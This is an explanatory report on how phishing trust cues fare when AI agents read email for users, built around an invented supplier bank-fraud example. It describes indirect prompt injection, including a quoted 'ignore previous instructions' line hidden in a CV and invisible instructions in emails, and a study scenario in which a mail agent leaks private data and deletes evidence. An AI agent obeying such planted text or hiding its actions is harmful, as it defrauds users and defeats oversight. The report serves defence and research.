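# Whether people's cues for judging emails, files and warnings still work when an AI agent reads for them

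## How a threat reaches a user through an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads content and takes actions for a user, such as sending email or buying goods. Without an agent, people judge emails, files and websites themselves, using trust cues such as the sender's address, the wording, where a link leads and whether the browser shows a warning. A trust cue is anything a person uses to judge whether a message, file, site or request is legitimate. Researchers have spent two decades studying how well these cues work against phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts in order to get money, passwords or access. That research mostly concerns people who read the messages themselves. Someone who delegates the reading to an agent sees its summary, its report of what it has done, or an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny a specific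 action before it runs.

Ordinary consumers now use agents like this. OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to its $20 plan on December 2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, says they can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that a user can copy the agent in on a conversation.

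Meta's competing agent, Muse, is free for most uses. Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up between September 8 and October 21, and that a quarter of them use it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. The number of accounts overstates active use, though. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, citing internal data, that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

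### A supplier changes its bank details

Suppose an office manager at a small firm gets an email from the accounts department of Harlow Packaging, a supplier she has used for years. The email says Harlow has changed banks and asks her to pay its open invoice, for $4,180, into a new account. The claim is false, and the account belongs to a criminal.

The example is invented, but the fraud is common. The FBI's page *Business email compromise* describes criminals who send messages that appear to come from a known source making a legitimate request, such as a regular vendor sending an invoice with an updated mailing address. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, more than for any other type of crime except investment fraud.

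If the office manager opens the email herself, she can check several details. The sender's address may contain a hyphen that Harlow's real one lacks. Her usual contact signs off with a first name, and this message doesn't. The phone number at the bottom may differ from the one in her records. These signs aren't conclusive, and sometimes there are none. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) warns that criminals frequently use legitimate accounts they have broken into, in which case the address is genuine. Her best protection then is to verify the message through another channel. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises customers to call the vendor on a number they already know, never on one given in the message.

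Suppose instead that she leaves it unopened and asks an agent to handle the week's supplier emails and prepare the invoices for payment.

### What the agent does with the inbox

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the working loop of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An email agent can run on the same cycle with different tools:

1. The agent's software places the office manager's request in a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt also holds standing instructions from the developer and a list of available tools, such as searching the mailbox, opening a message, editing a supplier's record or scheduling a payment.
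2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a search for this week's supplier emails.
3. The software runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The Harlow email now sits in the same prompt as the office manager's request.
4. The model plans its next step from everything in the prompt and requests further calls, perhaps to open an attached invoice or draft a reply. The software appends each result in turn.
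5. When the model stops requesting tools, it writes a message to the user, and control returns to her.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single pass through this process, and the user gets one message at the end. Bolin points out that the main product is often something other than this message, such as the code a programming agent changes. For an email agent, it would be the replies it sends, the records it edits and the payments it schedules.

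Each new request from the user is sent to the model with the earlier conversation, including the results of tool calls, so the text of the Harlow email can still be in the prompt when she asks about something else that afternoon. Many agents also keep longer-term notes. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Devil is in the Context* that once an attacker's rule gets into these notes, it may return in a later session as trusted guidance, with no record of where it came from.

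### Why content can act as a command

The threat enters at step 3 through untrusted content, which is any email, page, file or tool result that the agent reads and that someone other than the user may have written. An attacker who can't reach the agent directly can still send email to an inbox it reads. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in untrusted content so that an agent reading it follows them. *Not what you've signed up for*, an early paper on the technique from 2023, described working attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

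*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that instructs a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction in text that the recruiter supplied as data.

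A similar weakness in older software allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. A model takes in its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a 2026 paper on detecting injections, notes that text from sources with different levels of trust also passes through the same layers inside the model, with no hard boundary between them.

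Developers label the text in a prompt. In Codex, for example, every item has a role, and the developer's instructions rank above the user's. Developers also train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. These measures make attacks harder, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with broad privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model inherently confusable and says they should limit what it has the power to do.

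An agent that could perfectly separate data from instructions could still be fooled by the Harlow email. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is content to describe if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if she asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Supplier emails often contain requests that the office manager wants the agent to act on, and a real supplier that had changed banks would write much the same email as the criminal did. An agent that ignored every instruction in its inbox would be safe but nearly useless. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) examines this tension. The model should not obey planted text, but it also should not drop text that looks like an instruction when the task depends on it.

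An agent often has to judge whether an email is true, as people always have. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In its example, a friendly follow-up email about restructuring materials asks the reader's assistant to send an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the email worked half the time when the user made one particular request. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents with persuasive emails that contained no planted commands. Agents that safely handled every message from older phishing collections could still fall for emails tailored to those agents, although some resisted much better than others.

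### Relayed deception and hijacked action

The false Harlow email can do its damage along two routes, and they call for different defences.

One route is relayed deception, in which a false claim or harmful link reaches the user through the agent's own answer. For example, the agent writes a summary for the office manager: "Harlow Packaging has changed banks. The $4,180 invoice is due Friday and should go to the new account below." She logs in to her bank and makes the payment. The agent did what she asked and reported the email accurately, but she was deceived without ever seeing the extra hyphen in the address.

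In the other route, the agent itself replaces the account number in Harlow's record and schedules the payment. This is a hijacked action, meaning one that the agent takes or proposes because of untrusted content and not because the user wanted it. An agent with authority over payments may do this simply because it treats the email's announcement as true, but the email could also contain a hidden command. Chang and colleagues describe instructions placed in a page's hidden code, which an agent receives but a person looking at the normal view does not see. A hidden line in the Harlow email might direct the agent to update the record and then archive the message.

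How much of a hijacked action the office manager sees depends on the agent's design. She may see only a final report that the agent has dealt with all supplier emails and scheduled six invoices. If the agent must ask before paying, she may see "Pay Harlow Packaging $4,180?" The name and amount are correct, but the prompt may not show the account number, which is the only wrong detail.

An approval prompt like that one combines the two routes, because a deceived agent passes the deception on to its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern agent-mediated deception, in which an attacker manipulates the agent and the agent's output then misleads a person who trusts it. In one of their test scenarios, a participant asks a mail agent to review and reply to emails, and the agent sends out private information and deletes the evidence. They argue that delegation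 also changes the user's state of mind, so that someone who would ask "Is this safe?" about an unexpected email asks "Is this done?" about a task they have handed over. Few participants in their experiment noticed anything wrong, which offers some support for this argument.

The distinction matters to a designer because a control on the agent's actions works only when the agent is the one acting. OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's software can block the transmission or show the user the information and ask her to confirm. This check could catch a hijacked action, but it can't catch the payment if the agent summarises the Harlow email and the office manager then pays the criminal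 through her own bank. In that case the sink is her own ability to make payments, and only the content of the summary could have helped her.

### Trusting less and judging better

Telling users to trust their agents less may help, depending on how they act on their suspicion. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how safe the thing being trusted actually is. Measuring it requires counting the outcomes of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

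For an approval prompt, a hit is refusing a harmful request, a miss is approving a harmful request, and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one. The invented counts below are for three users who each answer 200 approval prompts, 20 of them for harmful requests.

| User | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2 | 18 | 18 | 162 |
| Wary | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
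| Discerning | 16 | 4 | 9 | 171 |

The wary user refuses half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, while the trusting user refuses a tenth of each. Neither can tell the two kinds of request apart, and they differ only in how often they refuse. In a study that counted only refusals of harmful requests, the wary user would look like the better judge because she stops five times as many. The discerning user refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and this gap between the two rates shows calibration.

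General wariness may still be worthwhile. The wary user has 8 fewer misses than the trusting user but 72 more false alarms, so wariness is the better policy if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Here it probably does, since a miss could lose her $4,180 and a false alarm means a phone call to Harlow. But her refusals also block legitimate work, and a user who has to turn down half of what her agent proposes will soon doubt that the agent is useful.

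However careful a user is, she can't distinguish a fraudulent payment from a genuine one if the screen shows her the same thing for both. Suppose the prompt reads "Pay Harlow Packaging $4,180?" whether the account is genuine or a criminal's. Unless she checks elsewhere, she will refuse both payments at the same rate. To judge better from the screen, she needs to see some difference between them, such as a line stating that the account number changed this morning because of an email.

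A tenth of the requests in the table are harmful, which makes all three users look better than they would with a lower base rate, the share of harmful cases among all the cases a user sees. In most inboxes the base rate is presumably far lower. If 20 requests in 10,000 were harmful, and the discerning user, the best judge of the three, still refused 80% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones, she would refuse 16 harmful requests and 499 legitimate ones. About 97 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes.

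## Listing the cues people use to judge emails, websites and files

A trust cue helps people tell real from fake only if it appears more often with one than with the other. Harlow Packaging's logo appears on Harlow's emails, but a criminal can copy it in seconds, so the office manager learns almost nothing from seeing it. Writing from Harlow's real address is harder, because the criminal usually has to break into a Harlow mail account first. The table shows what each common cue can be evidence of and what an attacker must do to fake it.

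| Cue | What it can be evidence of | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's name | Who the writer claims to be | Typing the name into a mail program |
| Sender's address | Control of an account at that domain | Registering a lookalike domain for a few dollars, or breaking into the real account |
| Relationship | Past dealings with the recipient | Research on the recipient, or a stolen mailbox |
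| Expectation and timing | Knowledge of something under way, such as an open invoice | Inside information, or luck in a mass mailing |
| Wording and errors | The writer's care and fluency | Copying a real email or using a language model |
| Logos and layout | Access to public images | Copying them |
| Link address | Which site will open | Registering a lookalike domain |
| Browser padlock | An encrypted connection to the site | Getting a certificate, which is cheap or free |
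| File name and icon | What the sender wants the file to look like | Typing a name and choosing a picture |
| File type | Which program opens the file and whether it can run code | Disguising the end of the file name |
| Prompt to enable macros | A program inside the document | Nothing, since the prompt is real and the attacker only has to talk the reader into accepting it |

A file's type is a more useful cue than its name or icon, but people may not see it. Windows by default hides the ending of familiar file types, so a program called "invoice.pdf.exe" appears as "invoice.pdf", and its maker can give it a PDF icon. Microsoft Office asks before running macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, or blocks them outright in many files from the internet. The prompt is good evidence that the document contains a program, which an ordinary invoice doesn't need. Attackers try to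 persuade people to accept it by giving a reason in the document, for example that the text will stay blurred until the reader enables macros.

### Judging a website by its appearance

People rely heavily on the cues that are easiest to fake. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 university staff and students 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. They scored the answers for 19 of the sites: seven genuine ones, nine copies of real phishing sites, and three fakes they built with more advanced tricks. Participants judged 11.6 of the 19 correctly on average, not much better than the 9.5 expected from random guessing. They knew they were looking for fakes, so people browsing normally would probably do worse.

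The most convincing fake copied the homepage of Bank of the West and used an address that spelled "west" with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Most mentioned the page's content as a reason for their decision, and two pointed to an animated bear, which they thought would take a lot of effort to copy. Six clicked on a security company's seal, which opened a genuine page vouching for the real bank's site. One person it fooled had an account at the bank and expert knowledge of security, and he checked every indicator in the browser.

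Five participants looked only at the page itself, not the address bar, and got the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9 out of 19. The eight who also looked at the address did significantly better, although both groups were very small. Appearance also misled people about honest sites. Seventeen of the 22 participants rejected a genuine page of the broker E*Trade, which had a plain design for mobile phones and an address on another company's domain.

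Checking a page's address doesn't protect readers who only check that it seems plausible. In *Deceit and Deception* (2007), Tsow and Jakobsson found that people gave high authenticity ratings to pages with deceptive addresses, such as one that put "www-" in front of a bank's name, as long as the address fitted the page. Third-party endorsement graphics raised the ratings of such pages further. An encrypted connection had some effect, but much less than a fitting address.

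Reading web addresses correctly may help people more than worrying about fraud. For *Behavioral Response to Phishing Risk* (2007), Downs, Holbrook and Cranor surveyed 232 computer users and had them role-play their responses to emails. Those who could interpret web addresses and knew what the browser's lock meant were less vulnerable to phishing, but how serious people thought the consequences would be did not predict their behavior. This is a correlation, and people who understand web addresses probably also know more about the web in general.

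### From an odd detail to a suspicion

People can judge an email by whether they know its supposed sender, a cue that websites usually lack. Dhamija and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jagatic and colleagues sent university students fake phishing emails. When the message appeared to come from a friend's address, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger's. The experimenters had identified the students' friends from information on the internet, so even this cue was fairly easy to fake.

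Downs, Holbrook and Cranor (2006), in *Decision Strategies and Susceptibility to Phishing*, interviewed 20 non-experts as they role-played handling possibly suspicious emails. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, summarise the participants' three lines of reasoning as being that the email seems to be meant for me, that it is normal to hear from companies I deal with, and that reputable companies send emails. All three apply equally to most genuine business email and to a fake that names the right company, and none of them helped people recognise a well-made fake. The participants could manage the risks they knew best but did not apply the same caution to unfamiliar ones. For example, someone might delete an email about a lottery win but believe a fake one giving a supplier's new bank details.

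Experts begin in much the same way. For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT specialists about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. They started by reading the message as an ordinary email and working out how it related to the rest of their lives, and as they read, they noticed small things that were off. In Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), Wash gives examples such as an executive too busy to proofread who suddenly writes without mistakes, or a bank that puts account information in an email when it normally sends people to its secure messaging system.

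These oddities made the experts uncomfortable, but they didn't suspect fraud until something, usually a link they were supposed to click, reminded them that phishing exists. They looked for technical details that could settle the matter only after that, and once they found them, they deleted or reported the email.

The Harlow email might never set off that second step. It contains no link, and it asks the office manager to pay an invoice, as she does every week. Even if she noticed the missing first name at the end, she could easily assume that someone new in Harlow's accounts department had written it. The Next Web's *You're just as good as a cybersecurity expert* (2021) describes a similar request at MacEwan University in Canada in 2017. An employee received an email, supposedly from a construction contractor, asking to change the account for payments of almost $12 million. The university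 paid the fraudster and found out a week later, when the real contractor called to ask when the money would arrive.

Wash and colleagues asked 297 Americans without technical training to recall one email they had found suspicious. They most often noticed a request to do something (76%), followed by the topic (52%), the links (44%), mistakes or poor quality (41%), and the sender's name (38%). The email was unexpected for 95% of them, and only 12% had ever dealt with the sender.

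The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because every email in the survey was one the respondent already suspected, and many harmless emails are unexpected too. The survey can't show how often an unexpected email is fraudulent, or how many frauds went unnoticed because they arrived when people were expecting something similar. One suspected message was a genuine but clumsy fraud alert from a company the respondent did business with, as a call to the company's familiar number confirmed.

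The survey gives better evidence of how people use knowledge that isn't in an email's text. One respondent recognised a fake at once because it claimed to come from a company that paid the respondent's firm for services, never the other way round. Another asked a colleague in person whether he had sent a strangely worded message. But such checks were uncommon. Eighteen percent asked someone else for an opinion and 6% tried to phone the supposed sender, while 36% looked more closely at the email address. Only 12% investigated a link, and more than a third of those did so by clicking on it.

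Urgency, a standard warning sign in advice about phishing, may do little to help people tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. In an experiment whose abstract appears in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, researchers varied whether emails were urgent and what readers stood to gain or lose. Large sums and promises of gain made people more suspicious of phishing emails. Urgency did not significantly affect their suspicion of phishing emails, but it did affect how they judged legitimate ones.

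### Scoring the Harlow email

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a method for estimating how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. Organisations that send staff simulated phishing emails need one, because a low click rate may only mean the email was easy to spot. NIST's slides on the method list click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%.

The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains the two parts of the score. The assessor first counts an email's cues from a list of 23, which covers errors, technical indicators, visual presentation, language and common tactics. Each instance counts separately, so five spelling mistakes count as five cues. A total of 1 to 8 is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many". Fewer cues make an email harder to detect as phishing.

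If the Harlow email is plain text and says the invoice is due on Friday, an assessor could reasonably count five cues: the lookalike domain, no named signer, no logo, time pressure, and the imitation of a normal business process. Another assessor might add a sixth for posing as a known contact, but either total falls under "few".

The other part, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. The assessor gives each of five elements an even score from 0 to 8, adds up the first four and subtracts the fifth, which reflects relevant training or warnings. Plausible scores for the office manager are:

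| Element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mimics a workplace process | 8 | Suppliers send her invoices by email |
| Has workplace relevance | 8 | Paying them is her job |
| Aligns with other events | 4 | Harlow does have an open invoice |
| Raises concern about not acting | 4 | A late payment could annoy a supplier |
| Has been the subject of training or warnings | 2 | She once took a general course on phishing |

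The alignment rating is 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 − 2 = 22. A rating of 18 or more is strong, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or below is weak. Few cues and strong alignment give the top difficulty rating, "very difficult". If she had received thorough training on exactly this fraud, the last element would rise from 2 to 8 and the alignment rating would fall to 16, but few cues with medium alignment is still "very difficult".

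The scale measures how hard an email is to detect, so it is a poor guide to which details the office manager should check. It gives a misspelt word the same weight as a false domain, although honest suppliers make spelling mistakes and don't normally write from somebody else's domain. It also doesn't count the mismatch with Harlow's usual phone number, because only someone who has that number, as she does in her records, can notice it. None of the 23 cues is a change in payment details, which is the only feature of the email that would redirect the money.

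### When a language model writes the email

Spelling mistakes used to help people spot fraudulent messages because many criminals wrote badly, wrote in a foreign language or took little care. A language model can write a polite, error-free supplier email at almost no cost, and it can imitate a particular person's writing if given a few of their genuine messages.

The Phish Scale gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a criminal writes the Harlow email with seven spelling mistakes and three grammatical ones. Those ten errors raise the cue count from 5 to 15. With that many cues and strong alignment, the email is rated only "moderately difficult" to detect. If he runs the draft through a language model, the errors disappear and the rating rises to "very difficult", although the story, the false domain and the bank account are the same.

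Fluent writing in other languages may matter even more. *Why They Ignore English Emails* (2021) surveyed 862 non-native English speakers in Germany, South Korea and Japan. They tended to ignore English emails without inspecting them carefully, especially if they lacked confidence in their English. The German and South Korean participants generally followed instructions in emails in their own language, also without careful inspection. Ignoring English emails must have protected people from some fraud, though it also made them miss legitimate messages. It doesn't protect them from an attacker who uses a model to write good German or Korean.

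This argument is based on what mistakes used to reveal. The studies of human readers described above date from 2021 or earlier and didn't test emails written by today's models, so they can't show how many more people now fall for them. Still, it is fairly clear that the absence of mistakes is no longer a reason to trust an email. A glaring mistake in an email from a bank is still a reason for caution, though mistakes are weaker evidence than they were because careful criminals now avoid the ones that honest people still make in a hurry.

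Tone has lost value for similar reasons, except where the reader knows the writer well. The office manager may notice that her usual contact never calls an invoice "outstanding". A criminal who has only Harlow's website can't know that, but one who has stolen a year of her correspondence can give it to a model as a sample. Models also make it less work to fit a story to each recipient, which a person used to do by hand. On the Phish Scale, models therefore raise premise alignment as well as lowering the number of cues.

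### Badges that browsers withdrew

Browser makers tried for years to supply a cue that attackers couldn't copy. Their most ambitious attempt was the extended validation certificate. An ordinary certificate shows that a website's owner controls its domain. To get an extended one, an organisation also had to prove its legal identity to the company issuing the certificate, and browsers then displayed the organisation's legal name beside the address.

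Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether anyone relied on the company name in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from 1% of the users of Chrome's main version and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people used the name to decide whether a site was safe, hiding it should have made them leave more often or take longer to hand over information. The experiment found neither effect. Users in both groups submitted forms at practically the same rate, 43.5% of visits to pages whose certificates included a company name. They accepted the browser's offer to fill in a saved credit card 55.5% of the time with the name showing and 55.9% without it.

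The experiment simulated a copy of a site that was perfect except for the missing certificate. A missing name might still have prompted someone to look more closely at a fake with an obviously wrong address. The name did attract attention. People who saw it were far more likely to open the browser's site information panel, but few did anything there.

The badge could also mislead people about who ran a site. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who got a certificate for "Stripe, Inc.", the name of a well-known payments company, by registering a company with that name in another US state. Another researcher got one for a company called "Identity Verified". Thompson and colleagues also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a familiar login page, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company's name. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable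 people felt about logging in.

Drawing attention to the address instead didn't work either. In another of their surveys, 1,180 people saw a Google sign-in page whose address began with Google's name but ended in the domain of TinyURL, a link-shortening service. The end of the domain name shows who controls a site, so this page belonged to TinyURL, but 85% of people identified it as Google. The survey tested seven ways of displaying the address, several designed to make the real domain stand out, and none made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

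By August 2019, Google and Mozilla had both announced that Chrome and Firefox would stop displaying the company name prominently (Hunt, *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*). Callan, who worked for Sectigo, which sells the certificates, objected in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* (2019) that they were a highly effective way to establish who runs a site. His argument identifies a real distinction between whether a certificate's information is accurate and whether people use it. But a cue that people don't use can't protect them, and the Stripe certificate shows that an accurate legal name can still mislead.

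The padlock lasted a few years longer. It meant that the connection was encrypted, so others on the network couldn't read or alter what the user and the site sent each other. Browsers had displayed it since the 1990s, but in May 2023 Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Chrome would replace it with a neutral settings icon. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, only 11% of participants in a 2021 Google study correctly understood what the lock meant, and by then most phishing sites had one too. In 2019, the FBI had warned people not to trust a site because it showed a padlock.

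Simple arithmetic shows why the padlock stopped being useful. Suppose that 99% of genuine sites and 90% of phishing sites have one. Seeing the padlock then raises the odds that a site is genuine by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. A missing padlock would be much stronger evidence, because it would be ten times as common on phishing sites as on genuine ones. But people are poor at noticing something that isn't there, as Dhamija and colleagues pointed out in 2006. Some of their participants trusted padlocks in the web page, where any designer can place one, more than the browser's own.

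A reassuring badge can therefore do harm even when it is accurate. The padlock correctly showed that the connection was private, but many people took it to mean that the site was honest. A criminal can meet the technical requirement for the badge and benefit from the misunderstanding. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers focus on warning people about suspicious sites instead of reassuring them about ordinary ones.

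### Which cues carry real information

An attacker can copy some cues from public material, including the sender's display name, logos, professional design, security seals, file icons and good prose. These cues feel informative, but they prove almost nothing when they look right. The padlock is similarly poor evidence that a website is honest. A problem with any of these cues can still be a reason to look further.

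The domain in an address carries more information if the reader compares it with one she already knows, because an attacker can register only a similar domain to Harlow's, not the same one. Even an exact match doesn't prove that an email is genuine. Researchers who examined 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organisations found hundreds of phishing messages from hijacked accounts, according to an abstract in the National Science Foundation's repository. These were a tiny fraction of the total, so a genuine address is still good evidence that everyday mail is legitimate. It is weaker evidence for a request to redirect a payment, because a criminal has good reason to break into an account to send one.

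An outsider will find it harder to copy what the recipient knows about her own affairs. The office manager knows which invoices are open, who at Harlow normally writes to her, and whether anyone mentioned a new bank when they last spoke. But a criminal who has read her correspondence with Harlow may know most of this too. If he then replies from Harlow's real email account in an existing conversation, every cue in the email may be right except the bank account number. If she checked that number against her records, she would see that it had changed, but she would still have to call Harlow to find out whether the change was genuine.

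## Checking which cues remain when the agent does the reading

When the office manager reads a two-sentence summary of the Harlow email, she sees only the trust cues that the agent passes on. Some cues disappear, others survive in the agent's wording, and the agent can check a few more thoroughly than she would. The table assumes an agent that can search her mailbox and supplier records but writes a plain summary with no security features. Its last column lists what a designer could display instead. Researchers have tested only a few of the entries on people, and most of them follow from how email and agents work.

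| Cue | Still visible in the summary? | Restated in the agent's words? | Can the agent check it better than a person? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's name | Usually | Yes, often as an established fact | No, because anyone can type a name | The matching entry in the user's contacts, or a note that none matches |
| Sender's address | Often not | Shortened to the name | Yes, against every earlier email | "First email from this domain" |
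| Relationship | Partly | Yes, for example as "your supplier" | Yes for written dealings, no for calls and meetings | Number and dates of earlier emails |
| Expectation and timing | Partly | Yes, as a due date | Yes, if the records contain a matching order | The matching order, or a note that there is none |
| Wording and errors | No | The agent's prose replaces them | Possibly, against the writer's earlier emails | The key sentence, quoted exactly |
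| Logos and layout | No | No | There is little to check | Nothing |
| Link address | Often only as link text | Sometimes, as the agent's own link | Yes, and it can look up the domain's age | The full domain beside the link |
| Browser padlock and warnings | Not if the agent does the browsing | Rarely | Yes, if its software consults lists of known phishing sites | The warning itself, passed on to the user |
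| File name and type | The name, perhaps | Yes, for example as "the invoice" | Yes, without running anything in the file | The true file type and any macros |
| Bank details | Only if the agent includes them | Yes, as payment instructions | It can spot a change but can't tell whether the change is genuine | Old and new numbers, with the source of the change |

Losing the logo matters little, because it proved almost nothing about whether an email was genuine. Wording is now similarly weak evidence. In the user study for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing found emails written by a language model realistic and rated them less suspicious than phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

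Losing the sender's address is more serious. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) used sensors to track people as they went through a simulated inbox and found that paying attention to the sender can make them less susceptible to phishing. People can't check the address if a summary gives only the name "Harlow Packaging". But looking at the sender doesn't always help. Among 35 fake, model-written emails in the spear-phishing study, those with a more credible sender aroused less suspicion.

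### The Harlow email in summary

According to the agent's summary, Harlow Packaging has changed banks and $4,180 is due on Friday. The supplier's name was a label that a stranger typed in the email, but it is now the subject of a sentence written by the office manager's own agent. The summary doesn't show the extra hyphen in the address or the missing first name at the end of the email, but it keeps the deadline and the pressure it creates.

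The agent also passes on the change of bank, but it might turn "An email from Harlow asks for payment into a new account" into "Harlow has changed banks", which states as fact something nobody has checked. It might also add the phone number from the bottom of the email in case she has questions. Calling to confirm is sensible, but if she uses that number, she will reach the criminal.

The same agent could give her more evidence than the email does. Its summary might read: "This email asks you to pay Harlow into a new account. It comes from a domain that has never written to you before, and its phone number differs from the one in your records." She could have found this herself, but she would have needed several searches and a reason to start them. The IT experts Wash interviewed looked for technical evidence only after something had made them suspicious. An agent can run the same searches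 on every email that mentions a payment, however ordinary the email seems.

If the criminal has broken into Harlow's real email account, the email passes the domain check. The agent can still point out the changed account number, but the office manager has to call Harlow on the phone number she already had.

### What an agent can check for itself

Emails carry evidence of their origin that most people never look at. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message cryptographically, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key the domain's owner has published. The receiving server normally writes the results into the email's technical header, where an agent could read them.

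These checks can expose a criminal who types Harlow's real address into the sender field, but not one who has registered the hyphenated domain, since he can set up SPF and DKIM for it himself. They also miss someone using a hijacked Harlow account, because those messages come from Harlow's servers. A summary that described the sender as "verified" because the checks passed would therefore invite the same misunderstanding as the browser padlock.

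An agent can use only the evidence its software supplies. The agents that Tan and colleagues tested received each email's sender, subject, body and links, but no authentication results or earlier correspondence, so they had to judge mostly from the address and the story in the email.

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) showed that phishing detection depends heavily on the developer's standing instructions. He tested 11 models with ten different sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions stressed security and 97% when they stressed efficiency. With the security instructions, however, the 11 models also blocked an average of 57% of legitimate emails, so most models behaved like the wary user in the earlier example.

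Naming a specific cue worked much better, but not for every kind of email. When Litvak told GPT-4o-mini to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links, it caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But in 73 of the phishing emails, the attacker had used the same domain for the sender's address and the link, and the model caught only 30.1% of those. With this rule, the model also blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked to another company's site, such as a colleague's message with a link to a shared document.

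This rule can't be applied to the Harlow email, which contains no link. Litvak argues that agents need facts from outside the message, such as the age of a domain. For the office manager, the most useful outside fact is probably the domain Harlow has written from before. Litvak chose fast, cheap models and left out those that reason at length, so his error rates may not apply to stronger agents. But the rule is weak whichever model reads the email, because an attacker can make the two domains match.

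Tan and colleagues labelled the persuasion techniques in 180 phishing emails and compared them with newer agents' responses. The agents missed an email more often if it appeared to continue existing work, which would help the Harlow criminal, and less often if it relied on urgency or authority. These correlations were weak, at 0.24 for continuing work and about −0.2 for urgency.

A small experiment found a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 safely handled 25% of the emails when they posed as continuing work and 100% when they used authority and urgency instead. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 67% and 100%. All these percentages are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that each is based on about a dozen emails. Still, a routine message about an open invoice is more like the emails these agents missed than the ones they caught.

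### Instructions that no person can see

Every cue in the table is a feature of something a person could see, but hidden instructions aren't visible. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, a March 2026 report from the security company Permiso, explains that attackers can hide instructions in an email with common formatting tricks. The office manager could open such an email, examine the address, read every visible word and find nothing wrong.

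Before agents, text that nobody could see couldn't persuade anyone. Now an agent can read hidden text, and that text can alter a summary or trigger a payment. Advice about spotting phishing is useless against it because the user can't see it. She could notice only the effects, such as a warning in the summary that doesn't appear in the email, and to notice that she would have to read the email she had delegated to the agent.

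The agent's software is better placed to deal with hidden text. It can compare the text a person would see with the full text of the message, then remove or report any hidden text. Reporting every difference would cause many false alarms, though, because ordinary marketing emails often contain a hidden line that supplies the inbox preview. Removing hidden text also would not remove a visible command at the end of a long document.

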